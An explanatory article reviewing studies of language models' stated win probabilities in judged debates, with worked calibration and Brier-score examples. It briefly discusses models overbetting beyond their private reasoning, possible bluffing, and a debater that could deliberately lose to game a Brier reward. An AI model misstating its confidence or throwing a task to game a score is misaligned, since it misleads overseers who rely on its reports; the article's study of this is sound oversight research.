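# Do language models know when they are winning a debate? Stated win probabilities and actual outcomes

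## Stated win probabilities, verdicts and calibration

In a debate between language models, two AI systems that generate text argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks a winner. Researchers stage these debates mainly to study how people, or weaker AI systems, might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Debates can also test self-knowledge, because an experimenter can ask each debater for its chance of winning, as a number from 0 to 100, and compare the answer with the judge's decision. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, collected these numbers from ten models. The average was far above 50, although only one of the two debaters can win each debate. Models that are overconfident on average could still be more likely to win when they state higher numbers, so that has to be tested separately.

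### How a debate between models works

A debate starts from a motion, which the Proposition defends and the Opposition attacks. A typical motion would require the G20 countries to join a single carbon-trading market instead of running national carbon taxes. The organisers assign each model a side, regardless of the view it would give if asked directly. Each debater writes a fixed number of speeches, often three: an opening that sets out its case, a rebuttal that answers the other side, and a closing that argues why its case has held up.

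In a sequential debate, the second speaker reads the first speaker's latest argument before replying. Earlier experiments found that this format can bias the judge towards whoever speaks second. To avoid this, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had debaters write each round at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each debater had three turns of about 100 words.

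The verdict is the judge's choice of winner after reading the transcript. The judge may be a person, another language model or a panel, and the rules often forbid a tie. The debater gives its stated win probability in response to a separate request, usually after a speech. Researchers also call this verbalised confidence because the model writes it as text, like the speech itself.

### Winning and being right

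A stated win probability is a forecast of the verdict, so it can differ widely from the debater's confidence that its side is true. Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate, one defending a true statement about a scientific or technological development and the other a false one. Human judges without expertise in the subject chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards, so the false statement still won about 42% of the verdicts. A copy arguing the false side to those judges would have been about right to put its chance of winning at 42%, even if it was certain that its statement was false.

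The right win probability also depends on the judge. The true side won about 90% of debates of this kind when the language model GPT-5.2 judged them, and about 79% when Claude Sonnet 4 did. To state an accurate probability, a debater therefore has to estimate how the particular judge will react, as well as how strong its own arguments are. Many motions, including the one on the carbon market, have no answer key to settle which side was right.

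Most work on debate among several models does not measure a debater's estimated chance of winning. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) separates debate for oversight, where a judge weighs competing arguments, from debate for answer generation, where models exchange and revise answers to improve their joint output. In debate for answer generation, "confidence" normally means the probability that an answer is correct. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026), for example, two models first answer a question independently, each with a confidence. Each then reads the other's reasoning and answers again with a new confidence, and a formula merges the results into one answer with one probability. The researchers prompt the models to collaborate rather than compete, and they score the confidence against known correct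 answers.

The difference shows up when both models report 80%. If they agree on an answer, both can be right, and the simplest merging formula treats the second model as fresh evidence for the first:

0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94.

(Elahi and colleagues then scale such figures down, because models that have read each other's reasoning partly repeat the same evidence.) Two opponents in a judged debate who both report 80% are competing for a single verdict, and one of them will lose. Other collaborative systems also collect confidence in an answer. For example, *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale of 0 to 10, and *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) uses a scale of 0 to 100. Results from these systems do not transfer to forecasts of a verdict without further argument.

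### Why win rates average exactly 50%

If every debate has one winner and one loser, *n* debates produce 2*n* appearances and *n* wins, so the win rate across all appearances is exactly 50%. This is true for any debaters and any judge. Even if a judge gave every verdict to the Opposition, the Opposition would win 100% of its appearances and the Proposition 0%, and the average would still be 50%.

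Individual models can win much more or less than half of their debates. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 had a better than 60% chance of beating each of three other models, so each of those three had less than a 40% chance against o3.

The average win rate is 50% when taken over appearances, but not necessarily when taken over models. Suppose model X beats Y twice and Z once. Their win rates are 100%, 0% and 0%, which average 33%, even though three of the six appearances were wins. Prasad and Nguyen's ten models took part in between 11 and 13 debates each, so a plain average of their win rates need not be exactly 50%.

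Stated win probabilities should average 50% across all debaters, but a model with good evidence that it is the stronger side can justifiably state 70%.

### Four measures

**Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A debater is calibrated if it wins about 70% of the debates in which it states a 70% chance of winning, about 60% of those in which it states 60%, and so on. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) defines calibration in the same way for any forecast of a yes-or-no event. The usual check is a reliability diagram, which plots the observed frequency against the stated probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal. When forecasts take many different values, the analyst has to group them first, and the choice of groups can change the diagram. Dimitriadis and colleagues got very different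 diagrams for one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, when they used 9, 10 and 11 groups.

**Average overconfidence**, a much coarser measure, is the mean stated win probability minus the actual win rate, in percentage points. Medical statisticians call the same comparison of averages "calibration-in-the-large", as in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*. A value of zero does not guarantee calibration. For example, a debater that states 30% in half its debates and 70% in the other half, and wins half the debates in each group, has an average overconfidence of zero even though both stated probabilities are wrong.

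**Discrimination** is the degree to which a debater states higher win probabilities in debates it wins than in debates it loses. The simplest measure is the mean probability in won debates minus the mean in lost debates. Another is the share of all pairs of one won and one lost debate in which the won debate had the higher probability, with ties counting half. Medical statisticians call this the C-statistic. It is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0.5 for an ordering no better than chance. A value below 0.5 means the debater tends to state higher probabilities in debates it loses. Adding ten percentage points to every stated probability raises average overconfidence by ten points but does not change discrimination.

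The **Brier score** is the average of the penalty (*p* − *y*)² over all forecasts, where *p* is the stated probability as a fraction and *y* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Lower is better. A debater that states 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if it wins and 0.64 if it loses. Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, proposed the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He added up the penalties for "rain" and "no rain", so his version runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure. The score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster expects the lowest penalty when it states the probability it actually believes.

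A little algebra shows what goes into the score. If a debater states *p* in a group of debates and wins a share *w* of them, its average penalty in that group is

(*p* − *w*)² + *w*(1 − *w*).

The first term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. The second remains even when the stated probability is exactly right, because the verdict in any single debate is still uncertain. It peaks at 0.25 when *w* is one half, and it shrinks as a debater gets better at separating likely wins from likely losses.

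### Three debaters who each win half their debates

Imagine three debaters, A, B and C, who each win half of their debates. A always states a 50% chance of winning. B states 80% in half of its debates and wins 60% of those, and it states 60% in the other half and wins 40% of those. C also states 80% in half of its debates and 60% in the other half, but it wins 40% of the debates in which it states 80% and 60% of those in which it states 60%.

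| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean stated win probability | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Average overconfidence | 0 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Mean number in wins minus mean in losses | 0 points | +4 points | −4 points |
| C-statistic | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The formula above gives the last row. For B, it gives 0.2² + 0.24 = 0.28 in both groups. For C, it gives 0.24 for the debates at 60%, where the stated probability is correct, and 0.4² + 0.24 = 0.40 for the debates at 80%, so the average is 0.32.

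A has the best score, but it states the same perfectly calibrated probability every time, so nobody could use it to tell a coming win from a coming loss. Brier advised forecasters who cannot tell one occasion from another to do this, always stating the long-run frequency. B is badly overconfident, but its stated probabilities are informative because it is more likely to win when it states 80% than when it states 60%. Subtracting 20 percentage points from each of B's probabilities makes them calibrated and gives a Brier score of 0.24, which is better than A's. The same correction makes C's average right but brings its score only to 0.28, because C is still more likely to lose the debates for which it states the higher probability.

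B and C have the same average overconfidence, so a study that reports only that figure cannot show the difference between them. The Brier score does rank them, but it combines level and ordering in one number. Statisticians often split it into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. The uncertainty term is 0.25 for all three debaters, and B's score is 0.04 − 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.28.

If the split replaces each of C's stated numbers with the win frequency observed at that number, the sum is 0.08 − 0.01 + 0.25, and C gets as much credit for discrimination as B does. In a sense that is fair, since anyone who knew C's habit could reverse its numbers. Dimitriadis and colleagues allow only corrections that preserve the order of the forecasts, so their method would pool C's two numbers and give 0.07 − 0 + 0.25. The discrimination term isn't negative in either version, so anyone who suspects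 a debater of being like C has to check whether its higher stated probabilities go with more wins or fewer.

Improving calibration alone can make predictions worse. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a method for recalibrating image classifiers, programs that assign pictures to categories. On a test with 100 categories, the method cut the miscalibration part of the Brier score by more than 90%, but the share of pictures classified correctly fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. The probabilities matched the frequencies largely because they no longer distinguished one picture from another, much as A's probabilities match the frequencies.

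A pattern like C's also appears in real data, at least over part of the scale. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports a collaborative debate system in which answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were correct 62.9% of the time, and answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more only about 58%. Over the whole range, more confident answers were still slightly more likely to be correct, with a C-statistic of about 0.61 after the second round. These figures concern correct answers, and forecasts of a verdict would need to be tested separately.

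Stated win probabilities can therefore be wrong in level, if they are too high or too low on average, or in ordering, if they are no higher in the debates the model goes on to win. A small sample may not show whether either is right. Suppose B took part in twelve debates, and stated 80% in six and 60% in the other six. On average, it would win 3.6 of the debates where it said 80% and 2.4 of those where it said 60%, a gap of about one debate. In roughly one such sample in three, luck alone would give B no more wins at 80% than at 60%, so its real discrimination would be invisible or appear reversed.

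## The experiment of sixty debates between ten models

In their main experiment, Prasad and Nguyen ran sixty debates between different models, with ten models taking part in about twelve debates each. They then ran three further sets of sixty in which each model debated a copy of itself. The models' opening estimates of their chance of winning averaged well above 50% in three of the four sets, and by the closing speeches the average was above 50% in all four.

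### Models, motions and speeches

The ten models came from five companies, two from each:

- Anthropic: Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet
- OpenAI: GPT-4o mini and o3-mini
- Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B
- DeepSeek: DeepSeek Chat and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1
- Alibaba: Qwen-Max and QwQ-32B

Three of the ten models (o3-mini, QwQ-32B and the distilled DeepSeek model) are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. All ten were in use in early 2025 and are now several generations old. Some were among their makers' cheaper models even then, so the results are weak evidence about models from late 2026.

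The models debated six motions, none of which has an established correct answer. Besides the carbon market, they debated whether broadcasters should have to give political parties equal prime-time coverage, whether voters should be able to recall US state governors by petition, and whether the law should cap any one person's voting rights in a large social media company. They also debated whether governments should stop running space programmes and regulate private ones instead, and whether professors should campaign publicly on issues in their field.

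Each side gave an opening, a rebuttal and a closing. The debaters had detailed instructions. For example, they had to break each argument in an opening into a claim, its support and its connection to the motion. The instructions also described how a judge would weigh the debate, so the debaters had some basis for predicting whether they would win. A jury of AI models decided the winners.

Both sides wrote their openings at the same time, and in later rounds neither saw the other's current speech before writing its own, so they had the same information at every stage.

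After each speech, the debater privately stated its probability of winning and gave written reasons. At that point it had always seen one more of its own speeches than of its opponent's. For its first estimate it had seen only its own case, and for its last it had seen three of its own speeches and two of its opponent's. A careful forecaster would allow for the speech it had not yet read, but a debater that failed to do so would tend to think it was ahead.

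According to an appendix, Prasad and Nguyen chose some of the pairings between different models partly by win–loss record and partly by "confidence calibration metrics", rather than at random. Matching models with similar records makes for closer contests, but it also makes a model's win rate depend on which opponents it faced.

### Four conditions

In the **cross-model** condition, a debater could reasonably rate itself above its opponent. In the other three conditions, it has no basis for doing so because the opponent is the same model. With ten models each debating itself on six motions, there are sixty debates.

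In the **self-debate** condition, a model had to infer that two identical debaters have even chances, on average over the two sides. In the **informed** condition, the prompt gave the model's chance of winning as exactly 50%. In the **public** condition, the debaters could see each other's stated win probabilities, so a model might have bluffed with a high number or moderated its claims.

| Condition | Mean after opening | Mean after rebuttal | Mean after closing |
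|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| Self-debate | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| Self-debate, told 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Self-debate, public numbers | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 |

Debaters' average confidence that they would win rose by about ten or eleven points over the debate in three conditions and by seven in the informed condition. In the cross-model debates, it had already risen nearly five points by the rebuttal, after debaters had read their opponent's case for the first time.

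Publishing the numbers made almost no difference to the averages compared with the plain self-debates, but the paper does not settle which prompt the models saw, so this may be the wrong comparison. The main text describes the even chance in the public condition as "implied", as in the plain self-debates, but the prompt printed in the appendix includes a sentence giving the model's chance as 50%. If the models did receive that sentence, the public condition should be compared with the informed one, and publishing the numbers would seem to have added 13.5 points to the opening average. The results look much more as if the models did not receive it. For instance, o3-mini opened at exactly 50 in all twelve of its appearances in the informed condition, but averaged 72.1 in the public one.

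Anyone using the paper's own summary of these averages should watch for a misprint. Its Table 2 gives the mean opening number over all four conditions as 72.92, which is the cross-model figure repeated. The correct value is 62.62, as a later table has it, and as the four opening means confirm:

(72.92 + 64.08 + 50.00 + 63.50) / 4 ≈ 62.62.

The misprint makes the stated win probabilities seem to fall slightly over a debate, because the four closing means average 72.4. They actually rose by almost ten points.

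### Opening numbers by model

The next table breaks down the opening numbers by model, ordered by cross-model average. Each self-debate figure is based on 12 stated numbers, and each cross-model figure on 11 to 13.

| Model | Cross-model | Self-debate | Told 50% | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 79.1 | 76.7 | 55.8 | 69.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.8 | 70.8 | 50.4 | 71.7 |
| o3-mini | 77.5 | 70.0 | 50.0 | 72.1 |
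| GPT-4o mini | 75.0 | 67.1 | 57.1 | 72.9 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 74.6 | 54.6 | 49.2 | 56.3 |
| Qwen-Max | 73.3 | 62.1 | 43.3 | 64.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 71.7 | 71.3 | 54.6 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.5 | 68.8 | 53.3 | 63.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.3 | 56.3 | 50.1 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.4 | 43.3 | 36.3 | 34.6 |
| All appearances | 72.9 | 64.1 | 50.0 | 63.5 |

Every model's opening estimates in its cross-model debates averaged 65 or more, well above the 50 that would fit an equal opponent. The high overall average is therefore not due to a few overconfident models. The estimates also varied little, with a standard deviation of about 8 points across all 120 cross-model openings, so most lay between 65 and 81.

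The three reasoning models had the highest opening confidence in the cross-model debates. Calculated from the published means, they averaged 78.4, against 70.6 for the other seven models. In the plain self-debates, they averaged 72.5, against 60.5. Three models are too few to attribute the difference to reasoning, since they also differ from the rest in other ways. But the table doesn't support the idea that longer reasoning before a speech makes a model less confident.

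The average stated win probability fell by about nine points when models debated an identical opponent instead of a different one. DeepSeek Chat's estimate dropped by 20 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 22, which together account for almost half of the total fall. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimate did not change, and Gemma 3 27B's rose by a point. Those two models' estimates, both around 70%, depended little on who the opponent was.

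Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception in the self-debates, with an average stated win probability below 50% in all three conditions. Its opening estimates in the plain self-debates had a standard deviation of 27 points, so they were very low in some debates and high in others.

In an appendix, Prasad and Nguyen report a variant with four rounds instead of three, in which the average opening win probability was only 49.7, compared with 72.9 for all ten models in the main cross-model debates. They attribute the difference to the subset of five models that took part. But the same five models averaged about 72.7 in the main debates, so the choice of models cannot explain a gap of 23 points. Something else about the set-up must have mattered, and until someone identifies it, 72.9 is best read as the average under one particular procedure.

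### Exceptions to escalation

In the cross-model debates, Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only model whose average stated win probability did not rise. It was practically flat, going from 65.4 after the opening to 63.8 after the rebuttal and 64.0 after the closing. At the other extreme, Gemma 3 27B, also from Google, started at 67.5 and finished at 88.3, 24 points above Gemini.

The informed condition has more exceptions, which affect how to interpret its average. Two of the reasoning models stayed close to the 50% given in the prompt. o3-mini averaged 50.0, 52.1 and 50.0 after its three speeches, and QwQ-32B averaged 50.4, 50.1 and 50.4. Both had among the highest opening estimates when they weren't told their chances, so the high estimates elsewhere do not come from an inability to state a 50% chance and keep to it. The estimates from Claude 3.5 Haiku and the distilled DeepSeek model rose after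 the rebuttal and then fell by about two points, but still finished higher than they began.

The opening average in this condition was exactly 50.0 partly by chance. Most models opened at 50 or slightly above, and the lower openings of Qwen-Max (43.3) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (36.3) offset them. Qwen-Max then rose to 61.7 and Gemini to 53.9. These two models account for half of the average rise of seven points, and part of their rise was towards the correct figure.

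Without them, the average for the other eight models rose from 52.6 to 56.9. The models still moved away from the probability they had been given, and nothing in a debate between identical copies could justify that for both sides. But the rise is smaller than the published one, from 50.0 to 57.1, and two of the eight models did not show it.

### The conclusions drawn in the paper

Prasad and Nguyen report five patterns. Models start out overconfident, and they grow more confident as the debate goes on. In 61.7% of debates, both sides put their chance of winning at 75% or more. Models remain overconfident even when they debate a copy of themselves. The reasoning a model writes in private sometimes does not match the confidence it states. Prasad and Nguyen conclude that language models "lack the ability to accurately self-assess or update their beliefs" in tasks with several turns. They consider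 this a serious concern because people are using such models as assistants and agents without careful review.

The evidence for the first two patterns is strong for these models under this procedure. The averages are far from 50, almost every model contributes to them, and the self-debates rule out the explanation that each model thought its opponent was weaker. The averages alone can't establish the conclusion about self-assessment, because an overconfident model may still state higher numbers in the debates it wins, as the imaginary debater B does.

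Finding out whether any of the ten models were like that would require comparing their stated probabilities with the verdicts, and the final version of the paper has no table that does so. It reports the stated probabilities in great detail, by model, round and condition, but doesn't show whether a debater that gave 85% won more often than one that gave 70%. The omission is surprising because the experiment produced verdicts, and the pairings drew on win–loss records and some measure of calibration. Such a table would have been noisy with so few debates per model, but it would have addressed the question directly.

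The claim about updating needs a similar qualification. The average rise in confidence shows that the debaters as a group moved in the wrong direction, but their changes could still have been related to how the debate was going. If debaters added fifteen points when they were winning and five when they were losing, the average would rise by ten points, but the size of each rise would still help predict the verdict.

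### Later versions and repeats

The paper appeared on 25 May 2025, and Prasad and Nguyen revised it on 27 May and 9 June. A search in December 2026 found no later version, no publication in a journal or conference proceedings, and no repeat of the experiment with 2026 models. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (September 2026) still cites it as a 2025 preprint. Prasad and Nguyen released their code, which others could use to repeat the experiment.

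The nearest later work measures confidence in an answer. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two reasoning models debate questions about cause and effect and try to agree on an answer. Neither model's confidence ever fell below 60%. A model's confidence did not fall when it defended its answer against criticism, and when its partner persuaded it to switch, it was often more confident in the new answer than it had been in the old one. This clearly resembles escalation, since an opposing argument rarely left a model less sure of its final answer.

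In that setting, however, some of the increase in confidence may be justified. In 577 cases, the first speaker gave a wrong answer with more than 90% confidence and the debate then corrected it. A model that has just replaced a wrong answer with a right one has good reason to be more confident, but that reason does not apply to opponents in a judged debate.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* may help explain why arguing does so little to make stated win probabilities more accurate. In its collaborative system, second-round confidence had a correlation of 0.69 with first-round confidence, but only 0.10 with whether the answer was correct. The models largely carried their initial confidence forward. If debaters forecasting a verdict do the same, their closing estimates would largely be determined by their opening ones, which they state before reading anything from the other side.

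## Whether the stated number expresses a belief about winning

Several conditions must hold before we can conclude from a debater's "75" that the model expects to win three such debates in four. The debater must mean 75 as a probability, not as the size of a stake or a mark for its own speech. It must have no reason to state a number that differs from its estimate. The estimate must come from the debate, so that irrelevant changes in the wording of the request make little difference. The estimate should also be reflected in the reasons the model writes and in choices that depend on its chance of winning.

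"Belief" in this sense requires only that a single estimate lies behind a model's stated number, its reasons and its choices, not that the model has beliefs as people do. An analyst can measure calibration and discrimination whether or not such an estimate exists, by comparing the stated numbers with the verdicts. But if there is no such estimate, the high averages describe how models answer when asked for a win probability, and are little evidence of how a model would act when it is likely to fail.

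### What the payout rewards

Prasad and Nguyen asked for the numbers as bets, and an appendix to their paper describes a token payout in which the winner receives both debaters' bets and the loser forfeits its own. This can mean two things. Under what might be called the pot rule, the winner gets its own bet back and gains the opponent's. Under a bonus rule, the winner gains both amounts on top of what it already had.

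Suppose a debater believes that its chance of winning is *q*. It bets *a* tokens and its opponent bets *b*. Under the pot rule, its expected gain is

*q* × *b* − (1 − *q*) × *a*.

The debater's own bet appears only in the term for losing, so a larger bet increases its loss if it loses but doesn't change the *b* it collects if it wins. Its best bet is therefore 0, whether it thinks its chance of winning is 10% or 90%.

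Under the bonus rule, the expected gain is

*q* × (*a* + *b*) − (1 − *q*) × *a* = (2*q* − 1) × *a* + *q* × *b*.

Here the debater's own bet is multiplied by 2*q* − 1, which is positive when *q* is above one half and negative when it is below. A debater should bet 100 whether it estimates its chance of winning at 51% or 99%. Below one half, the best bet is 0, and at exactly one half all bets are equally good. The bet can therefore show which side the debater rates as more likely to win, but not how much more likely.

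The Brier score does reward honesty. By the same formula as for a group of debates, a debater that states *p* and believes *q* expects a penalty of

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The debater controls only the first term, which is zero when the debater states the probability it believes. The next table compares the rules for a debater that believes it has a 60% chance of winning and faces an opponent that has bet 75.

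| Number stated | Expected tokens, pot rule | Expected tokens, bonus rule | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 45 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 25 | 55 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 21 | 57 | 0.24 |
| 75 | 15 | 60 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 5 | 65 | 0.40 |

Only the Brier score makes 60 the best number to state for a debater that believes it has a 60% chance of winning. However, a small exaggeration barely lowers the debater's expected score. If the organisers paid 100 tokens minus 100 times the Brier penalty, the debater would expect 76 tokens for stating 60 and about 74 for stating 75.

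Rewarding debaters by Brier score would also create a problem because a debater, unlike a weather forecaster, can influence the event it forecasts. It could state a win probability of 0, lose on purpose by arguing badly, and get a perfect score. Organisers could avoid this by making the reward for winning much larger than the reward for forecasting, or by scoring only the estimate given after the closing speech, when the debater can no longer affect the result.

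### Whether the debaters played for tokens

A payout can influence a debater only if the debater takes it into account. At least one model seems to have done so, since the paper quotes a private note in which it gives the payout as its reason for betting the maximum. The note does not prove that the prompt contained the payout rule, because the word "bet" alone might lead a model to consider winnings.

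The stated numbers are better evidence. Debaters trying to maximise their expected tokens would have bet 0 under the pot rule, and 0 or 100 under the bonus rule. In the cross-model debates, most opening numbers lay between 65 and 81, so very few debaters can have been doing this.

A cautious player might choose a number in between, but that number would not be its probability either. Take a debater under the bonus rule that starts with 100 tokens and values every doubling of its tokens equally, which is a standard way to model caution. Its best bet works out as

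100 × (2*q* − 1) − (1 − *q*) × *b*,

or 0 if this is negative. Against an opponent that bets 75, a debater with a 75% chance should bet only 31, and a bet of 75 would imply a belief of about 91%. On this reading, the debaters would have been even more overconfident than their numbers suggest.

The debates in which the prompt gave the chance of winning as 50% count against reading the stated numbers purely as bet sizes. A cautious bettor with an even chance should bet nothing, but the opening numbers averaged 50.0, and o3-mini opened at exactly 50 every time. The models evidently gave a probability, or at least treated the bet and the probability as the same number. This is the best evidence that they used the 0-to-100 scale as the experimenters intended.

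Even a model that treats the scale as a probability could answer a few points higher because it associates a large bet with a large prize. The published averages can't separate that effect from a sincere overestimate. Running the same debates with a plain request for a probability, and again with a Brier reward, would show how much the betting language added.

A better rule might change little, since models may not respond to incentives as people do. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu tested a scheme that asks each voter to predict how the others will answer and, for strategic human voters, rewards truthful reports. When four language models judged 871 code review items, every variant of the scheme was less accurate than a plain majority vote, by about one percentage point. Liu notes that the scheme's assumptions fit the models poorly, because they are not strategic agents and share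 much of their training data. This is a reason to check that an incentive works on models before relying on its mathematics, although the test concerned how to combine votes and does not show that models would ignore a Brier reward.

Incentives during training may affect the stated number more than any payout offered in the prompt. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second program that scores its responses. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct. A model trained this way could state high numbers even if the payout had no effect on its answer.

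### The private reasons

If a debater wrote in its private reasons that its case was in trouble and then bet 85, the bet would be hard to take as its estimate of winning. Prasad and Nguyen used an automated comparison to look for such mismatches. Depending on the set of bets, it classed 83% to 94% as aligned with the reasons and 3% to 12% as overbetting, meaning that the number was higher than the reasons supported.

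The paper presents the mismatches as a concern about whether a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects whatever produces its answers. The large share of bets that matched the reasoning matters more for interpreting the stated win probabilities. Overbetting is too rare to explain the high averages. Even if 12% of bets were 100 when the reasoning supported only 50, they would raise the average by six points, while the opening average in the cross-model debates was 23 points above 50. Most of the excess must therefore come from bets that matched what the debaters wrote, so their reasoning was too optimistic as well.

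This makes deliberate bluffing unlikely, at least if a bluffing model would write a sober assessment in private and then state a higher number than that assessment supports. It does not show that the reasons caused the number. The same model wrote both for the same request, and a model that is going to state 80 can easily produce reasons that suit 80, as people do when they justify a judgement they have already made.

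The comparison is also coarse. A note saying that the opponent has left the main argument unanswered would fit a bet of 65, 75 or 85, and a classifier could not determine which fits best. A debater could therefore be overconfident by ten points in every debate, and its bets would still appear to match its notes. An experimenter could run a stricter test by altering the reasons, for example by deleting or adding a sentence about a weakness in the debater's case, and asking for the probability again. If the number stayed the same, the reasons would not be influencing it.

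### Changes in the wording of the request

A belief about winning should respond to information about the contest. In separate additions to the prompt, Prasad and Nguyen asked the debater to consider how its opponent could win, asked it to view the debate from a different perspective, and described the opponent as highly skilled.

| Addition to the prompt | Mean after opening | Mean after closing | Rise |
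|---|---|---|---|
| Consider how the opponent could win | 67.0 | 70.1 | 3.1 |
| Change of perspective | 71.0 | 76.7 | 5.7 |
| Opponent is highly skilled | 63.9 | 70.6 | 6.7 |

Without these additions to the prompt, the average stated win probability rose by ten or eleven points over a debate, and it rose by less with each of the three. The rise was smallest when debaters were told to consider how the opponent could win, at less than half the seven-point rise among debaters who were told their chance of winning was 50%. This makes sense if escalation comes partly from debaters attending mainly to their own arguments, since the instruction directs their attention to the other side.

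Stated confidence was still high. Debaters prompted to consider how they could lose finished at an average of 70.1%, while those told that their chance of winning was 50% finished at 57.1%. A developer who measured only how much confidence rose during the debate would rate the first prompt as the better remedy, even though it left average confidence 13 points further from 50%.

The description of the opponent as highly skilled is the most informative of the three, because it gives a debater a reason to state a probability below 50% unless it rates itself at least as skilled. The average opening estimate was 63.9%, almost the same as the 64.1% that models stated against a copy of themselves without that description. But when the prompt supplied the figure 50%, the average opening estimate was exactly 50%.

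So the models were far better at using a number they were given than at deriving one from a fact about the opponent. A model that opened at 50 in the informed condition may only have copied the figure from its instructions. The later rise is harder to explain as copying, because the debate was the only new material.

If the stated number expresses a belief, it should change with relevant information but not with the wording or layout of the request. Yet the average opening number was 23 points lower in the four-round variant than in the main debates for no known reason, and none of the three additions in the table is known to have had an effect that large.

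Outside debate, the role a model plays can also change its confidence. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B-instruct, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o question-answering tasks of varying difficulty and asked them to answer as an expert or a layman, or as people of different races, genders and ages. The models' stated confidence followed stereotypes about those people. Their confidence was also less sensitive to task difficulty than people's is.

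A debater is also given a role, that of advocate for one side. Advocates normally sound sure of their case, and a model that stays in character could state the number an advocate would give. This is a conjecture, since Xu and colleagues did not study debates, but an experimenter could easily test it by telling the model after the closing speech that its role is over and asking for the probability again. A large drop would suggest that the model gave the earlier number because it was playing an advocate.

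### Choices that contradict stated confidence

People often judge whether someone believes a forecast by how that person acts on it. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, applied this idea to seven language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured each model's confidence, then put the model in a situation where that confidence should have determined its actions.

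They began with a coin toss to check that the models could bet sensibly. The market put the probability of heads at 25%, the coin was fair, and the model had $100. A bettor who only wants the highest expected return should put the full $100 on heads. One who values each doubling of its money equally should bet a smaller sum, given by

(*q* − *m*) / (1 − *m*),

the best fraction of its money when it believes *q* and the market says *m*. For the coin this is 0.25 / 0.75, or a third. GPT-4o and both Gemini models made the best bet every time. GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small also chose the right side every time, and only Gemma 2 9B sometimes bet on the wrong one.

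Under this formula, the best bet rises steadily with the bettor's belief, so an observer who knows the market price can infer the belief from the size of the bet. The payout in the debates lacked this property. Even with the formula, the inference works only if the bettor values money in the assumed way.

In the main test, the models bet on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after their training data ended. No model bet on the side implied by its stated confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the other side in most cases. The models chose similar sides under both ways of valuing money, with a correlation of about 0.9, so something other than their stated confidence consistently guided the bets.

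Learning from the market price would make the models' bets smaller but would not reverse them. A sensible bettor who believes "yes" has an 80% chance and sees a price of 60% might lower their estimate towards 60%. As long as the new estimate is still above 60%, "yes" is underpriced and they should still bet on it.

A misunderstanding about betting is more plausible and could explain some of the reversals. If a model gives an event 80% and the market gives it 90%, the better bet is on "no", even though the model rates "yes" as more likely. A model that bets on the more likely outcome would then count as contradicting itself. The coin toss could not reveal this mistake, because both sides of a fair coin are equally likely. The prompt may have encouraged the mistake by stressing that the model should bet in line with its beliefs.

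Two further tests by Pal and colleagues involve no odds, so that explanation does not cover them. In one, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool. Pal and colleagues told the models that the tool was reliably correct and to use it only if unsure. A model whose confidence guides its behaviour should search more often when its confidence is low. The test measured this with a rank correlation between confidence and how often the models skipped the search, which is 1 if skipping always becomes more frequent as confidence rises. The correlations were mostly positive but moderate. For Mistral Small's verbal confidence, the correlation was effectively zero, so its stated numbers did not predict when it would search.

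In the other test, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. The models were somewhat more likely to keep answers they were more confident in, but they also gave up some they were confident in and defended some they doubted. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were clearly the most consistent. The Gemini models did no better than the much smaller open models.

The models' calibration was only weakly correlated with their consistency, averaging 0.17 across the tests, compared with 0.51 between consistency and task performance. Both figures come from only seven models, all now old, so neither is strong evidence. Regardless of these figures, it is logically possible for a model to give well-calibrated probabilities and then act without regard to them.

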